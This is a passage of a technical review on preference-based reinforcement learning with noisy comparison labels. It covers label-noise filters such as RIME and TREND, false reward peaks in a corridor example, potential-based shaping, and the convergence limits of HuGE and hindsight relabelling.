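RIME's results fit the prediction fairly well. In every case, doubling the number of labels brings its score close to the one at the next lower flip rate, and the remaining differences are within the spread between runs. The result on Hammer is similar over a wider range. By the formula, 80,000 labels at a 30% flip rate and 20,000 at 10% are each equivalent to 12,800 clean labels. RIME succeeded 58.5% of the time with the first set and 46.5% with the second. The formula is approximate and five runs are few, so the agreement could be partly luck. Still, for RIME at flip rates up to 30%, the main effect of noise seems to be that more labels are needed to reach a given score.

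On Button-press, PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time with 10,000 labels at a 10% flip rate but only 26% of the time with 20,000 labels at 20%, although the second set should contain slightly more information. On Hammer, its success rate fell from 36.6% with 20,000 labels at 10% to 8.6% with 80,000 at 30%. A shortage of information can't explain these results, because RIME did well with the same budgets and flip rates. The cause is more likely to be how PEBBLE uses the labels. A reward model that memorised individual wrong labels could produce this pattern, but the experiment did not test for memorisation.

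### Flip rates of 40% and above

The simple cost in labels breaks down for RIME too when the flip rate is high enough. Cheng and colleagues tested it with up to ten times as many labels:

| Task and flip rate | 1,000 labels | 5,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 35% | 404 | 440 | 504 |
| Cheetah, 40% | 247 | 347 | 393 |
| Walker, 40% | 498 | 501 | 555 |
| Walker, 45% | 164 | 211 | 313 |
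| Walker, 50% | – | 145 | 217 |

At a 40% flip rate, 10,000 labels should be worth 400 clean ones. On Walker, RIME scored 894 with labels worth 360 clean ones, but here it reached only 555, possibly because its filter depends on the reward model being more reliable than the labels. If the model learns the wrong pattern early, RIME will discard correct labels that contradict the pattern and keep wrong labels that agree with it. More labels then may not correct the model.

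At a flip rate of 50% (the last row), the labels carry no information about the task, yet the return was 217 with 10,000 labels and 145 with 5,000. That difference must come from chance or some other effect of training, so part of the gain at 45% may not come from the content of the labels.

Even the nearly flat row for Walker at 40% doesn't prove that noise lowers the best performance RIME could ever reach. The experiment varied the number of labels but not the length of training, and the return might have kept rising with more environment steps. The good results at 20% and 30% also don't prove that RIME would eventually match training on clean labels. Its best scores at a 20% flip rate were 894 on Walker and 477 on Quadruped, compared with 959 and 678 with error-free labels, and two label budgets are too few to tell where the curve would level off.

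The numbers also depend on who runs the experiment. Li and colleagues followed RIME's set-up and got Walker returns of 848, 633, 363 and 120 at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Their return at 30% was about half of the 741 that Cheng and colleagues reported, and their return at 40% was about a quarter of Cheng and colleagues' figure. On Quadruped at 30%, the two groups' returns were close, at 313 and 301. Both groups found a steep decline, but they differ widely on how much noise RIME can tolerate.

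### Which remedies work best?

Researchers in other areas of machine learning had already developed many defences against wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues added four of them to PEBBLE and compared the results with RIME at a 30% flip rate:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button-press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
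| with mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| with truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| with high-loss labels dropped | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing had almost no effect, as in B-Pref. It makes the reward model less confident about every label, so it does little to separate right labels from wrong ones.

The two alternative losses limit how much any one label can affect training. Ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as the model becomes more certain that a label is wrong, so a few reversed labels can have a very large influence. Mean absolute error is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner, so it can never exceed 1. If P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the average loss under random flips is

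(1 − ε)(1 − P) + εP = (1 − 2ε)(1 − P) + ε

This is the loss on the correct label multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. Flips therefore make the loss flatter without moving its minimum, as long as ε is below one half. But a label has little effect when the model strongly disagrees with it, even if the label is right, so the model is slow to correct its confident mistakes. Truncated cross-entropy is a compromise that keeps the first four terms of the series (1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …, where P is now the probability of the recorded winner. The full series equals the ordinary loss, but the first four terms add up to at most about 2.08.

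Adaptive denoising training, which drops the labels with the highest loss, was the best of the four on every task. It gradually increases the share of labels it drops, here up to 30%. That maximum equals the flip rate, which nobody would know in advance with real people. RIME doesn't need the flip rate, but it has several settings of its own to tune. RIME's lead is also uncertain on some tasks. On Quadruped, its return was 301, compared with 295 for adaptive denoising training, and both had standard deviations of nearly 200.

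A badly chosen filter can be worse than none. When Cheng and colleagues replaced RIME's moving lower threshold with a fixed one of 0.5, its return on Walker fell from 741 to 98, below the 431 that PEBBLE reached with no filter. The fixed threshold rejects a label whenever the model gives the labeled winner less than a 61% chance of being preferred, which probably removes many correct labels early in training. The best fixed threshold they tried reached 468.

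The warm start helped most where labels were scarce. On Walker, with 1,000 labels, the filter alone raised the return from 431 to 457 and the warm start alone raised it to 483, but together they raised it to 741. On Button-press, with 20,000 labels, the filter alone raised success from 22.0% to 64.7%, and adding the warm start raised it to 80.0%.

### Later filters

A model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. To reduce this risk, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side. In each batch, every model picks the 60% of labels with the lowest loss, and the next model trains on them. The models start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

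On Hammer at a 40% flip rate, this raised the share of correct labels in training from 60% to about 80%. Out of every 100 labels, the models kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones and discarded about 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. If the remaining errors were random, the 60 labels left would be worth about five times as much as the original 100. But they probably aren't random, because the wrong labels that survive are the ones that fit the models' predictions. Passing labels between models worked better than training each model on its own selection, which in turn beat PEBBLE.

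TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The policy starts by imitating them and keeps doing so on part of each training batch. With these demonstrations, TREND reached over 80% success on Button-press, Hammer and a drawer-opening task when 40% of labels were flipped. On Button-press at this rate, PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model filter alone reached about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised that to about 90%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the demonstrations, which gave the policy new and correct information about the task. Demonstrations alone were not enough, because PEBBLE and RIME did worse than TREND even with the same ones.

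All these filters evaluate each label separately. If the data records who gave each label, a method can also estimate how reliable each labeler is. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiplied the predicted score gap by a learned trust value for each labeler, much like the worker competence in Shejole and colleagues' model. When someone consistently chooses the worse clip, their trust value turns negative, and the model learns from the opposite of their answers.

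Reversing the reward and every trust value fits the labels equally well, so the system could learn to do the opposite of the task. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with equal trust in everyone, which lets the majority set the reward's direction. In synthetic tests where most labelers were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also outperformed PEBBLE and RIME on four control tasks with some adversarial labelers. But it can't help in the usual experiment with one scripted teacher, because there are no other labelers to compare that teacher with.

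### Other ways to rely less on each label

Another option is to give the agent a rough reward before it sees any labels. Cao and colleagues add the output of a learned network to a simple prior reward, so the labels are needed only to correct the prior. One such prior rewards moving the robot's hand towards the object and the object towards its target. On Button-press, MRN without a prior succeeded 16.0% of the time at a 10% flip rate and 2.3% of the time at 15%. With the best prior at each rate, success rose to 98.8% and 48.7%.

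Cao and colleagues' 16.0% is far below the 93.1% that Cheng and colleagues reported for PEBBLE on the same task at the same flip rate. But Cao and colleagues used a different algorithm and stopped after 500,000 environment steps, while labelling in the PEBBLE test continued for about a million steps.

Some recent methods avoid fitting a separate reward to each comparison. They train the agent offline, on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it act in the environment. Early labelling mistakes therefore can't change which behaviour the recordings contain. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) learns one representation of all the preferred clips together, so a single wrong label should have less influence. Its returns stayed stable up to a 20% error rate, while some competing methods lost up to 73% on particular data sets. At a 40% error rate, every method got worse.

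Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) removed the reward model in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. Their system first uses unlabelled recordings to learn which states tend to follow which actions and to train a policy that can perform many tasks. A list of numbers, the task vector, specifies which task the policy should perform. The preference labels help to find the right vector and to fine-tune the system around it. With 2,000 clean labels, the system averaged a score of 847 over four Quadruped tasks, compared with 631 for the best competing offline method. Its performance fell gradually as the flip rate rose to 20%, but it still outperformed the competing methods at that rate.

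In a separate test without added flips, Yang and colleagues cut the number of labels from 2,000 to 200, and performance fell by only about 10%. By the earlier formula, flipping 20% of 2,000 labels should hurt performance no more than cutting them to 720. The gradual decline is roughly what we would expect if the flips mainly reduced the effective number of labels.

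## Why can reinforcement learning on a noisy reward stop short of the goal?

An agent trained on a noisy reward can settle into behaviour that never completes the task. The learned reward may give its highest total to the wrong behaviour (a wrong optimum), so that an agent that maximises it perfectly still fails. Or the learned reward may favour the right behaviour, but the agent is stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The two failures look the same from outside, but better exploration can help only when the agent is stuck at a local optimum.

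### How label errors create false peaks

Most of the agents in the experiments so far are model-free, meaning they learn by trial and error from rewards, without a model that predicts what each action will do. A common type, the policy-gradient method, assigns each action a probability, runs some episodes, raises the probability of the actions that led to more predicted reward than expected, and repeats. The agent improves by making small changes to what it already does, and it learns only about the places it visits.

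If every label correctly shows which of two states is closer to the goal, the learned reward can rise all the way along the route. Wrong labels can reverse the order of two neighbouring states in the learned reward, creating a false peak, which is a state other than the goal that has a higher reward than the states around it.

Putting one pair of neighbouring cells in the wrong order is enough to block the route to the goal. A corridor of 11 cells has ten such pairs. If the reward model orders each pair by the majority of its labels, and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, one label per pair puts all ten in the right order only 11% of the time. Three labels per pair raise this to 33%, and 15 raise it to 96%. Real reward models may need fewer labels because they pool information from similar states. Enough labels on every pair would remove the false peaks in the reward that uniform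 noise creates, but not those that come from people repeating the same mistake.

### A corridor with two false peaks

The cells are numbered 0 to 10, with the start at 0 and the goal at 10. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays, and then collects the learned reward of the cell it is in. The learned reward is 0.6 at cell 3, 0.7 at cell 7, 0.9 at cell 10 and 0.2 everywhere else. The goal correctly has the highest reward, but cell 3 has a higher reward than five of the cells between it and the goal.

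Suppose the agent has reached cell 3 and has T steps left. Staying there earns 0.6T. Walking to the goal takes seven moves, which earn 0.2 five times, 0.7 at cell 7 and 0.9 on arrival, or 2.6 in total. The agent then earns 0.9 on each remaining step, so the walk is worth

2.6 + 0.9(T − 7) = 0.9T − 3.7

Walking to cell 7 and staying there earns 0.7T − 1.5.

| Steps left at cell 3 | Stay at cell 3 | Walk to cell 7 | Walk to the goal |
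|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 13 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 33.5 | 41.3 |

With up to 12 steps left, the agent earns the most by staying at cell 3, because it would not have enough time at the goal to make up for the low rewards on the way. The reward therefore has the wrong optimum, and even an agent with a perfect map of the corridor and unlimited computing power would stay at cell 3.

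With 13 or more steps, walking to the goal earns the most reward, but an agent that stays at cell 3 is at a local optimum. If it usually steps back whenever it leaves the cell, slightly raising its chance of moving right only lowers its reward.

Discounting, like a short episode, can make it optimal to stop short of the goal. Many algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor γ once for each step of delay. In an endless episode, staying at cell 3 is the best policy if γ is below about 0.896, and walking to the goal is best if γ is higher.

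If someone can demonstrate the task, scoring the demonstration with the reward model can tell the two failures apart. If the demonstration scores higher than the trained policy, the agent has failed to find the reward's optimum. If a good demonstration scores lower, the reward is higher for the wrong behaviour, so a better search won't help.

### Why random exploration rarely finds the goal

The direct route from cell 3 to the goal is seven moves right in a row. If left, right and stay are equally likely, the chance of this is (1/3)⁷, or 1 in 2,187.

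Counting indirect routes, an agent moving at random reaches the goal within 13 steps about once in 59 attempts. But with 13 steps left, walking directly to the goal earns 8.0, only slightly more than the 7.8 for staying, and any delay removes that advantage. To earn more than it would by staying, the agent has to move right seven times in a row and then remain at the goal for six steps. If a move into the end wall leaves the agent where it is, two of the three actions keep it at the goal, so the chance of the whole sequence is (1/3)⁷ × (2/3)⁶, or about 1 in 25,000.

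Longer episodes make the problem easier because the agent can reach the goal in two stages. With more than 15 steps left, cell 7, the second false peak, is worth more than cell 3, and reaching it takes only four moves right in a row, a chance of 1 in 81. From there the goal is three moves away, a chance of 1 in 27.

Training also makes exploration rarer. Each step the agent spends in cell 4 instead of cell 3 earns 0.4 less reward, so the algorithm lowers the probability of moving right. Suppose the agent eventually acts at random on only 10% of its steps and otherwise stays at cell 3 or moves back toward it. The chance of a move right is then 1 in 30, and the chance of seven in a row is about 1 in 22 billion.

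*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a similar chain of states in which only the last one gives a reward. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next policy update, weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so it is tiny when the policy almost never reaches the reward. A small gradient can mean that the policy is nearly optimal or that it doesn't visit the states that matter.

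The same paper proves that a small gradient does imply a nearly optimal policy if the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state and training starts often enough in the states that the best policy would visit. In a long corridor episode, starting some attempts between cell 4 and the goal could therefore free the agent from the local optimum. But with 12 or fewer steps left at cell 3, staying there would still be the best policy under the learned reward.

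### How an early error can prevent its own correction

The discussion so far has assumed that the learned reward is fixed. If people keep comparing new clips during training, their labels can correct the reward, but only for behaviour that appears in clips from the current policy.

Collecting new comparisons during training works well when the reward model scores some behavior too highly. The agent adopts that behavior, people see it, and their labels lower the reward. Christiano and colleagues found that training often went badly without new comparisons. In the video game Pong, an agent whose reward model received no new labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

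A reward that is too low is harder to correct, because the agent avoids that cell and labelers stop seeing it in clips. Suppose cell 4 lost two of its first three comparisons with cell 3 because of flipped labels. At a flip rate of 20%, a majority of 15 labels would be right 99.6% of the time. But once the agent stays at cell 3, both clips in every new pair show it there, so none of the new labels concern cell 4.

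*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which any two attempts by a policy look more alike as the policy becomes less random. It proposes comparing an attempt by the newest policy with one by an older policy.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) demonstrated the loop in a simulated navigation task. It compared QPA, which collects labels only on the agent's recent behaviour, with its own method, which trains three agents and rewards two of them for behaving differently from the others. After the same four labels, both reward models favoured the same wrong region. After 20 labels, the QPA agent was still in that region, while PB² had found a path to the region with the high true reward.

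That was a single illustrated case, and the averages over five runs are less dramatic. With four labels, PB² scored −211 and QPA, the single agent, scored −406 (higher is better). With ten labels, QPA had caught up and was slightly ahead, at −112 against −126 for PB².

Label errors on similar clips again widened the gap between PB² and QPA. Driss and colleagues made a scripted teacher answer at random whenever the true returns of two clips were within 10% of each other. The two methods had done about equally well on a walking task with error-free labels, but with these errors PB² reached a return of about 750 and QPA about 400. A likely reason is that a single agent produces many similar clips, which this teacher labels at random.

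Training several reward models and comparing their predictions can fail to expose errors, because models trained on the same wrong labels can make the same mistake. When Driss and colleagues gave each agent its own reward model but no bonus for being different, the models turned out very similar, and the agents did about as well as QPA.

Other evidence supports asking about recent behaviour. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced QPA, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that other methods wasted many labels on behaviour the agent had already abandoned. Performance on walking and running tasks got worse when they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history instead of its recent attempts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for PB², because recent clips are useful while the agent is improving gradually but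 help much less when it has to cross a stretch of low predicted reward.

Another option is to compare the agent's attempts with those of a different policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that uses labels to correct a rough hand-written reward. Each label compares an attempt by the current policy with one by a fixed reference policy. When a label contradicts the original reward, the method tends to lower the reward of the rejected attempt rather than raise that of the preferred one, which suits false peaks, where the reward is too high. In some settings, these comparisons may not correct the reward enough for the best policy to score highest. The method can then instead compare the two policies that differ most in expected behaviour, among those the labels have not yet ruled out.

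### Is model-free learning to blame?

Torne and colleagues argue that model-free reinforcement learning would get stuck if it used their noisy goal selector as a reward. As evidence, they show a map of the selector's scores in the four-room maze. The map has three peaks, only one of which is at the goal. It shows that an agent could get stuck, but not how often this would happen or whether the agent would be at a wrong optimum or a local one. Model-free learning did reach the goal in both of their mazes when it had a clean distance reward.

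False peaks can also occur without any label errors. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents by their exact distance to the goal at the end of each attempt. An agent got 1 if it finished close enough to the goal and minus the distance otherwise. The goal always has the highest reward, so an agent that fails to reach it is stuck at a local optimum. This can happen when a wall stands in the way, because the agent may have to move further from the goal before it can get closer.

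Trott and colleagues tested this by training an agent in a maze with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. In all five runs, the agent learned to use a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. PPO also failed in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot.

A local optimum can appear even when the agent never needs to move away from the goal. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. Early in training, when it acted almost at random, switching a pixel on usually made the match worse. The agent, trained with PPO, therefore learned not to touch the pixels and made no progress. Similarly, in a Minecraft building task, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

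The deep Q-network (DQN), another model-free method, gradually learned the pixel task. It estimates the value of each action but takes some actions at random, so it kept trying the switch. DQN also needed a reward during the attempt, not just at the end, so exploration wasn't the only difference from PPO.

Trott and colleagues also got PPO to work by changing the reward. In their method, Sibling Rivalry, the agent makes two attempts from the same start to the same goal. Each attempt gets credit for finishing close to the goal and far from where the other one finished. The algorithm often leaves the closer attempt out of training if it didn't reach the goal, since it probably ended near a local optimum. With this change, PPO found the goal in all five maze runs. Hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal, succeeded in only one of five runs without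 the distance reward.

Using a model of the environment can help the agent escape a local optimum. In the corridor with 13 steps left, an agent that could predict the result of each move would calculate that walking to the goal earns 8.0 and go there. *UBP2* (2026) tested this kind of planning on a reward learned from comparisons. Its planner favours routes with a high predicted reward or high uncertainty, and in most tasks it succeeded earlier than model-free methods. It also succeeded earlier than planning without the preference for uncertainty, so the model accounted for only part of the advantage. Planning can't correct a learned reward that is highest for the wrong behaviour, and it will find that behaviour more efficiently.

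### Using the noisy signal only as a guide

In the corridor, the agent repeatedly earns 0.6 for standing in cell 3. Another approach is to keep the true reward for reaching the goal and add a reward only for changes in the noisy score. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to do this without changing which policy is best.

Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus

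F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor again. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the terms in between cancel. If the potential is zero after the episode ends, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best, however wrong the potential is.

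If the noisy scores in the corridor are used as potentials, with γ = 1, the agent earns an extra 0.4 for moving from cell 2 to cell 3, earns nothing extra for staying there, and loses 0.4 for moving on to cell 4. When the episode ends, the agent loses the potential of its last cell, so the extra reward adds up to −0.2 on every route from the start. If the true reward is 1 for each step at the goal, an agent at cell 3 with 12 steps left earns 6 by walking to the goal and 0 by staying. This removes the wrong optimum without making the scores less noisy or requiring a different learning algorithm, so the role of the noisy signal matters more here than the type of algorithm.

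Other kinds of extra reward don't have this guarantee. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching its goal. If each step towards the goal also earns 3, a step forward gains 2 in total and a step back loses 1. Riding back and forth for long enough then earns more than finishing. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start.

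Shaping doesn't guarantee fast learning, though. The agent still loses 0.4 at first when it leaves cell 3, so it can get stuck at a local optimum if it explores too little. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding Φ to an agent's initial value estimates leads to the same updates as shaping with Φ. A noisy potential is therefore like a bad first guess, which the agent can correct with enough experience. Better labels still speed up learning. If each potential equals the most reward the agent can earn from that state onward, the agent only has to look one step ahead to choose the best action.

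If the reward model keeps changing during training, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state must match the amount added when it arrived, or the terms won't cancel. The method also needs the true reward. Without it, every policy earns the same total and the agent has nothing to learn from. A program can often supply this reward by checking whether a robot has reached a position or opened a cabinet, but when Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips, people's comparisons were the only source of reward.

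## How can goal-conditioned learning use the same labels and still reach the goal?

Potential-based shaping adds noisy scores to the reward in a form that can't change which policy is best. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), the method that Torne and colleagues used in the simulated kitchen, leaves the scores out of the reward. The comparison labels affect only where the agent explores, and it learns how to act from a record of its own movements.

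HuGE trains a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the current state and a target state as inputs and tries to get from one to the other. In the corridor, the same policy could aim for any of the 11 cells. Training repeats six steps:

1. People compare pairs of states that the agent has visited and pick the one closer to the final goal.
2. The software fits the goal selector, a network that gives each state a score, to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
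3. The selector picks one visited state at random, favouring states with high scores. Torne and colleagues call this state a breadcrumb.
4. The agent goes back to the start and uses its current policy to head for the breadcrumb. It stops when it arrives, runs out of time or gets stuck.
5. From there it takes a number of random actions, which may lead to states it has never visited.
6. The software turns the whole attempt into training examples and trains the policy on them.

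People don't have to keep up with the agent. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, the software skips that batch of labels and continues training. After training, the selector is no longer needed because the policy receives the final goal directly.

### Learning from attempts that miss

Step 6 relies on hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the target. An attempt that misses its target is still a correct demonstration of how to reach the states along the way. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) traces hindsight relabelling to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. HuGE trains its policy in essentially the same way as that paper's method, goal-conditioned supervised learning.

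Suppose the agent is in cell 3 of the corridor and heads for the goal in cell 10, but moves right, right and then left. It has failed, since it ends up in cell 4. Its three moves still give six correct examples:

| Cell | Move | Target reached | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Right | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Right | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Right | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | Right | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Left | 4 | 1 |

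An attempt with T moves gives T(T + 1)/2 examples, so the 50 moves of one attempt in Torne and colleagues' four-room maze give 1,275. Training then works like ordinary classification. For each example, it minimises

−log π(move | cell, target)

which raises the probability that the policy repeats the recorded move when it is in that cell and has that target.

None of these examples contains a comparison label. Suppose a labeler wrongly says cell 3 is closer to the goal than cell 4. In a learned reward, that mistake would lower cell 4's reward and discourage the agent from entering it. In HuGE, it only makes the selector less likely to pick cell 4 as a breadcrumb. Moving right from cell 3 still leads to cell 4, and the training example still records that.

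Labels influence how many examples of each kind the agent collects, so wrong labels can unbalance the data even though they can't make an example false. If the agent spends too many steps in one place, the examples from that place can dominate the data and teach the policy to stay there. Torne and colleagues therefore end the approach to a breadcrumb as soon as the agent stops making progress, and leave repeated states out of the data.

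### What false peaks cost

If f(s) is the selector's score for state s, and a higher score means closer to the goal, the probability of picking s is

P(s) = exp(α f(s)) / Σ exp(α f(s′))

where the sum runs over all the states that the agent has visited. The constant α, the temperature, sets how closely the choice follows the scores. At α = 0, every visited state is equally likely. As α grows, the selector picks the state with the highest score more and more often. Torne and colleagues write this formula with a minus sign because they describe the score as a distance, although their training loss gives the closer state the higher score.

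Suppose the scores are the corridor's learned rewards (0.6 at cell 3, 0.7 at cell 7, 0.9 at the goal and 0.2 elsewhere). At α = 5, the goal has a weight of exp(4.5), or about 90, out of a total of 165. Once the agent has visited every cell, the selector picks the goal about 55% of the time, compared with 9% if it chose uniformly. It picks cell 7 about 20% of the time and cell 3 about 12%, so about a third of attempts go to these two false peaks.

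False peaks matter more before the agent has found the goal. Suppose it has visited only cells 0 to 6, can reliably return to any of them, and makes three random moves after each return. Those moves take it to cell 7 about 52% of the time from cell 6, about 19% from cell 5 and about 4% from cell 4. It can't reach cell 7 from cell 3, which is four moves away.

| How the selector picks a state | Chance of picking cell 3 | Average number of attempts to reach cell 7 |
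|---|---|---|
| Uniformly (α = 0) | 14% | 9 |
| α = 5 | 55% | 18 |
| α = 20 | 99.8% | About 4,000 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | Never |

The last row shows why every visited state needs some chance of being selected. Cells 4, 5 and 6 have low scores, but the agent has to start from one of them to get any further. The false peak at cell 3 doubles the number of attempts when α is moderate, and it blocks progress completely when the rule always picks the highest-scoring state.

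A false peak can also help if it lies at the edge of what the agent has explored. When the agent first reaches cell 7, the selector at α = 5 picks that cell 48% of the time, and the agent gets to cell 8 after about 4 attempts on average. With uniform selection, the agent would need about 11.

The best value of α depends on how reliable the scores are and, like the rationality constant β, on their scale. Uniform label noise partly limits the harm from unreliable scores, because flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores and make the selector's choices more even as the flip rate rises towards one half. But if people all make the same mistake, their labels can produce large gaps in the wrong direction, and a selector with a high α may almost never pick the states that matter.

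### What convergence requires

Torne and colleagues claim that wrong or missing labels make exploration worse, but that the policy still converges to the optimal solution. Such labels can't corrupt the examples the policy learns from, but correct examples alone aren't enough for convergence.

Someone must first specify the final goal correctly, separately from the comparisons. In the kitchen task, the goal is a set of target positions for the sliding cabinet, the microwave and the hinged cabinet. If one of those positions were wrong, HuGE would learn to put that door in the wrong place, and no number of comparisons would correct it.

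Random exploration must also be able to reach the goal from states that the agent can return to. Hindsight relabelling alone often isn't enough, as in Trott and colleagues' maze. Torne and colleagues show why in a maze of nine rooms. An agent that only relabelled its own attempts learned to reach goals in a few rooms, but when its target lay behind a wall, it walked into the wall. With uniform exploration, the agent found the target room but also visited all the others. Giving every visited state some chance of selection therefore guarantees little about how long the agent will take to reach the goal, because in a large environment each state's chance may be tiny.

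In some tasks, random moves can also ruin an attempt. When Torne and colleagues taught a real robot to draw the letter U, every stray stroke stayed on the board and spoiled the rest of the attempt. They kept the random part of each attempt short so that the robot extended its drawing slowly, and they started it with five imperfect demonstrations.

Finally, the policy has to learn the right behaviour from the examples. Ghosh and colleagues proved that it will learn this if every action has a predictable effect and the agent tries every action in every situation. If the policy's action probabilities are within δ of the ideal ones in every situation, its chance of reaching the goal in a task of T steps is within δT of the best possible. This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With an error of 1% and 50 steps, the guarantee allows a success rate up to 50 percentage points below the best possible.

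*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller proof for a family of methods that includes this one. If the environment has no randomness, data is unlimited and the starting policy has some chance of taking any action, the first update produces an optimal policy for the targets that the data covers. The paper also proves that performance stays close to optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic.

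Neither proof applies directly to HuGE, even in a deterministic corridor, because both assume that the policy takes the number of steps left as an input, and HuGE's policy takes only the state and the target. Suppose an attempt goes from cell 7 back to cell 6 and then straight to the goal at cell 10. Its first move becomes a correct example of how to get from cell 7 to cell 10. A policy that takes the number of steps as an input can learn that this move belongs to a five-step route. HuGE's policy may sometimes move left from cell 7 even when only three steps are left, which is too few for the detour.

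### When luck decides where the agent ends up

Randomness causes a more serious problem, because hindsight relabelling doesn't distinguish good actions from lucky ones. Suppose there are two routes to a goal, a bridge that holds half the time and a path that always works. If 90 of 100 attempts take the bridge and 10 take the path, 45 succeed by the bridge and 10 by the path. A policy that imitates the successful attempts then takes the bridge 82% of the time (45 of 55), although the path is twice as reliable.

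The other 45 attempts ended in the river. Relabelling turns them into correct examples of how to reach the river, but training on them doesn't make the policy less likely to choose the bridge when heading for the goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies this limit of the method, which never uses a failure to reach the goal as evidence against the actions that led to the failure.

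More data won't change the 82%. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling task in which one action always pays 1 and another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the attempts that earned 1 used the second action. A policy that imitates all the attempts that earned 1 gets an average of −0.17, however many it learns from. Standard simulated benchmarks have little or no randomness, so they mostly hide the problem.

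If there is only one goal, repeating the process can solve the problem. Suppose the agent makes new attempts with the policy that takes the bridge 82% of the time, and again imitates only the successes. Half of the bridge attempts fail each time, so the odds of taking the bridge halve with each round, from 9 to 1 at the start to 4.5 to 1, then 2.25 to 1. After ten rounds, the agent takes the bridge less than 1% of the time. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that this repetition converges to the best policy in a broad class of random environments. The policy can only use actions that the starting policy sometimes takes, so an agent that never tried the path would never learn to use it.

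This form of learning is widespread. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives examples from robotics and from language models that train on their own correct answers. But HuGE pools attempts at many different goals, which Brun and Sun's proof doesn't cover.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a very small example in which pooling fails. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one for room A and one for room B. Each button leads to its own room 60% of the time and to the other room 40% of the time, and the agent's target is equally likely to be A or B. The best policy presses the button for the target room and succeeds 60% of the time.

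Suppose the agent already has this policy and trains on its own relabelled attempts. Half of the attempts press each button. Of the attempts that end in room A, 60% pressed button A and 40% pressed button B while aiming for room B. After relabelling, all of them count as examples of how to reach A. The new policy therefore presses button A only 60% of the time when it wants room A, and its success rate is

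0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

which is barely better than guessing. Further rounds leave it at 52%. The damage is smaller when the buttons are more reliable. With buttons that work 90% of the time, success falls from 90% to 82%, and with buttons that work 99% of the time it falls only to about 98%.

In this example, the agent could recover the best policy by always taking its most probable action instead of choosing at random. That would not help in the first round of the bridge example, where the most probable action is the wrong one.

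*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) explains when pooling does harm. Relabelled imitation is equivalent to averaging the policies for all the goals, then giving more weight to actions that often lead to the chosen goal. The reweighting always helps, but the harm from averaging can outweigh that benefit if different goals call for different actions in the same state. Averaging does no harm if attempts at different goals pass through different states, and it can help if the goals call for similar actions.

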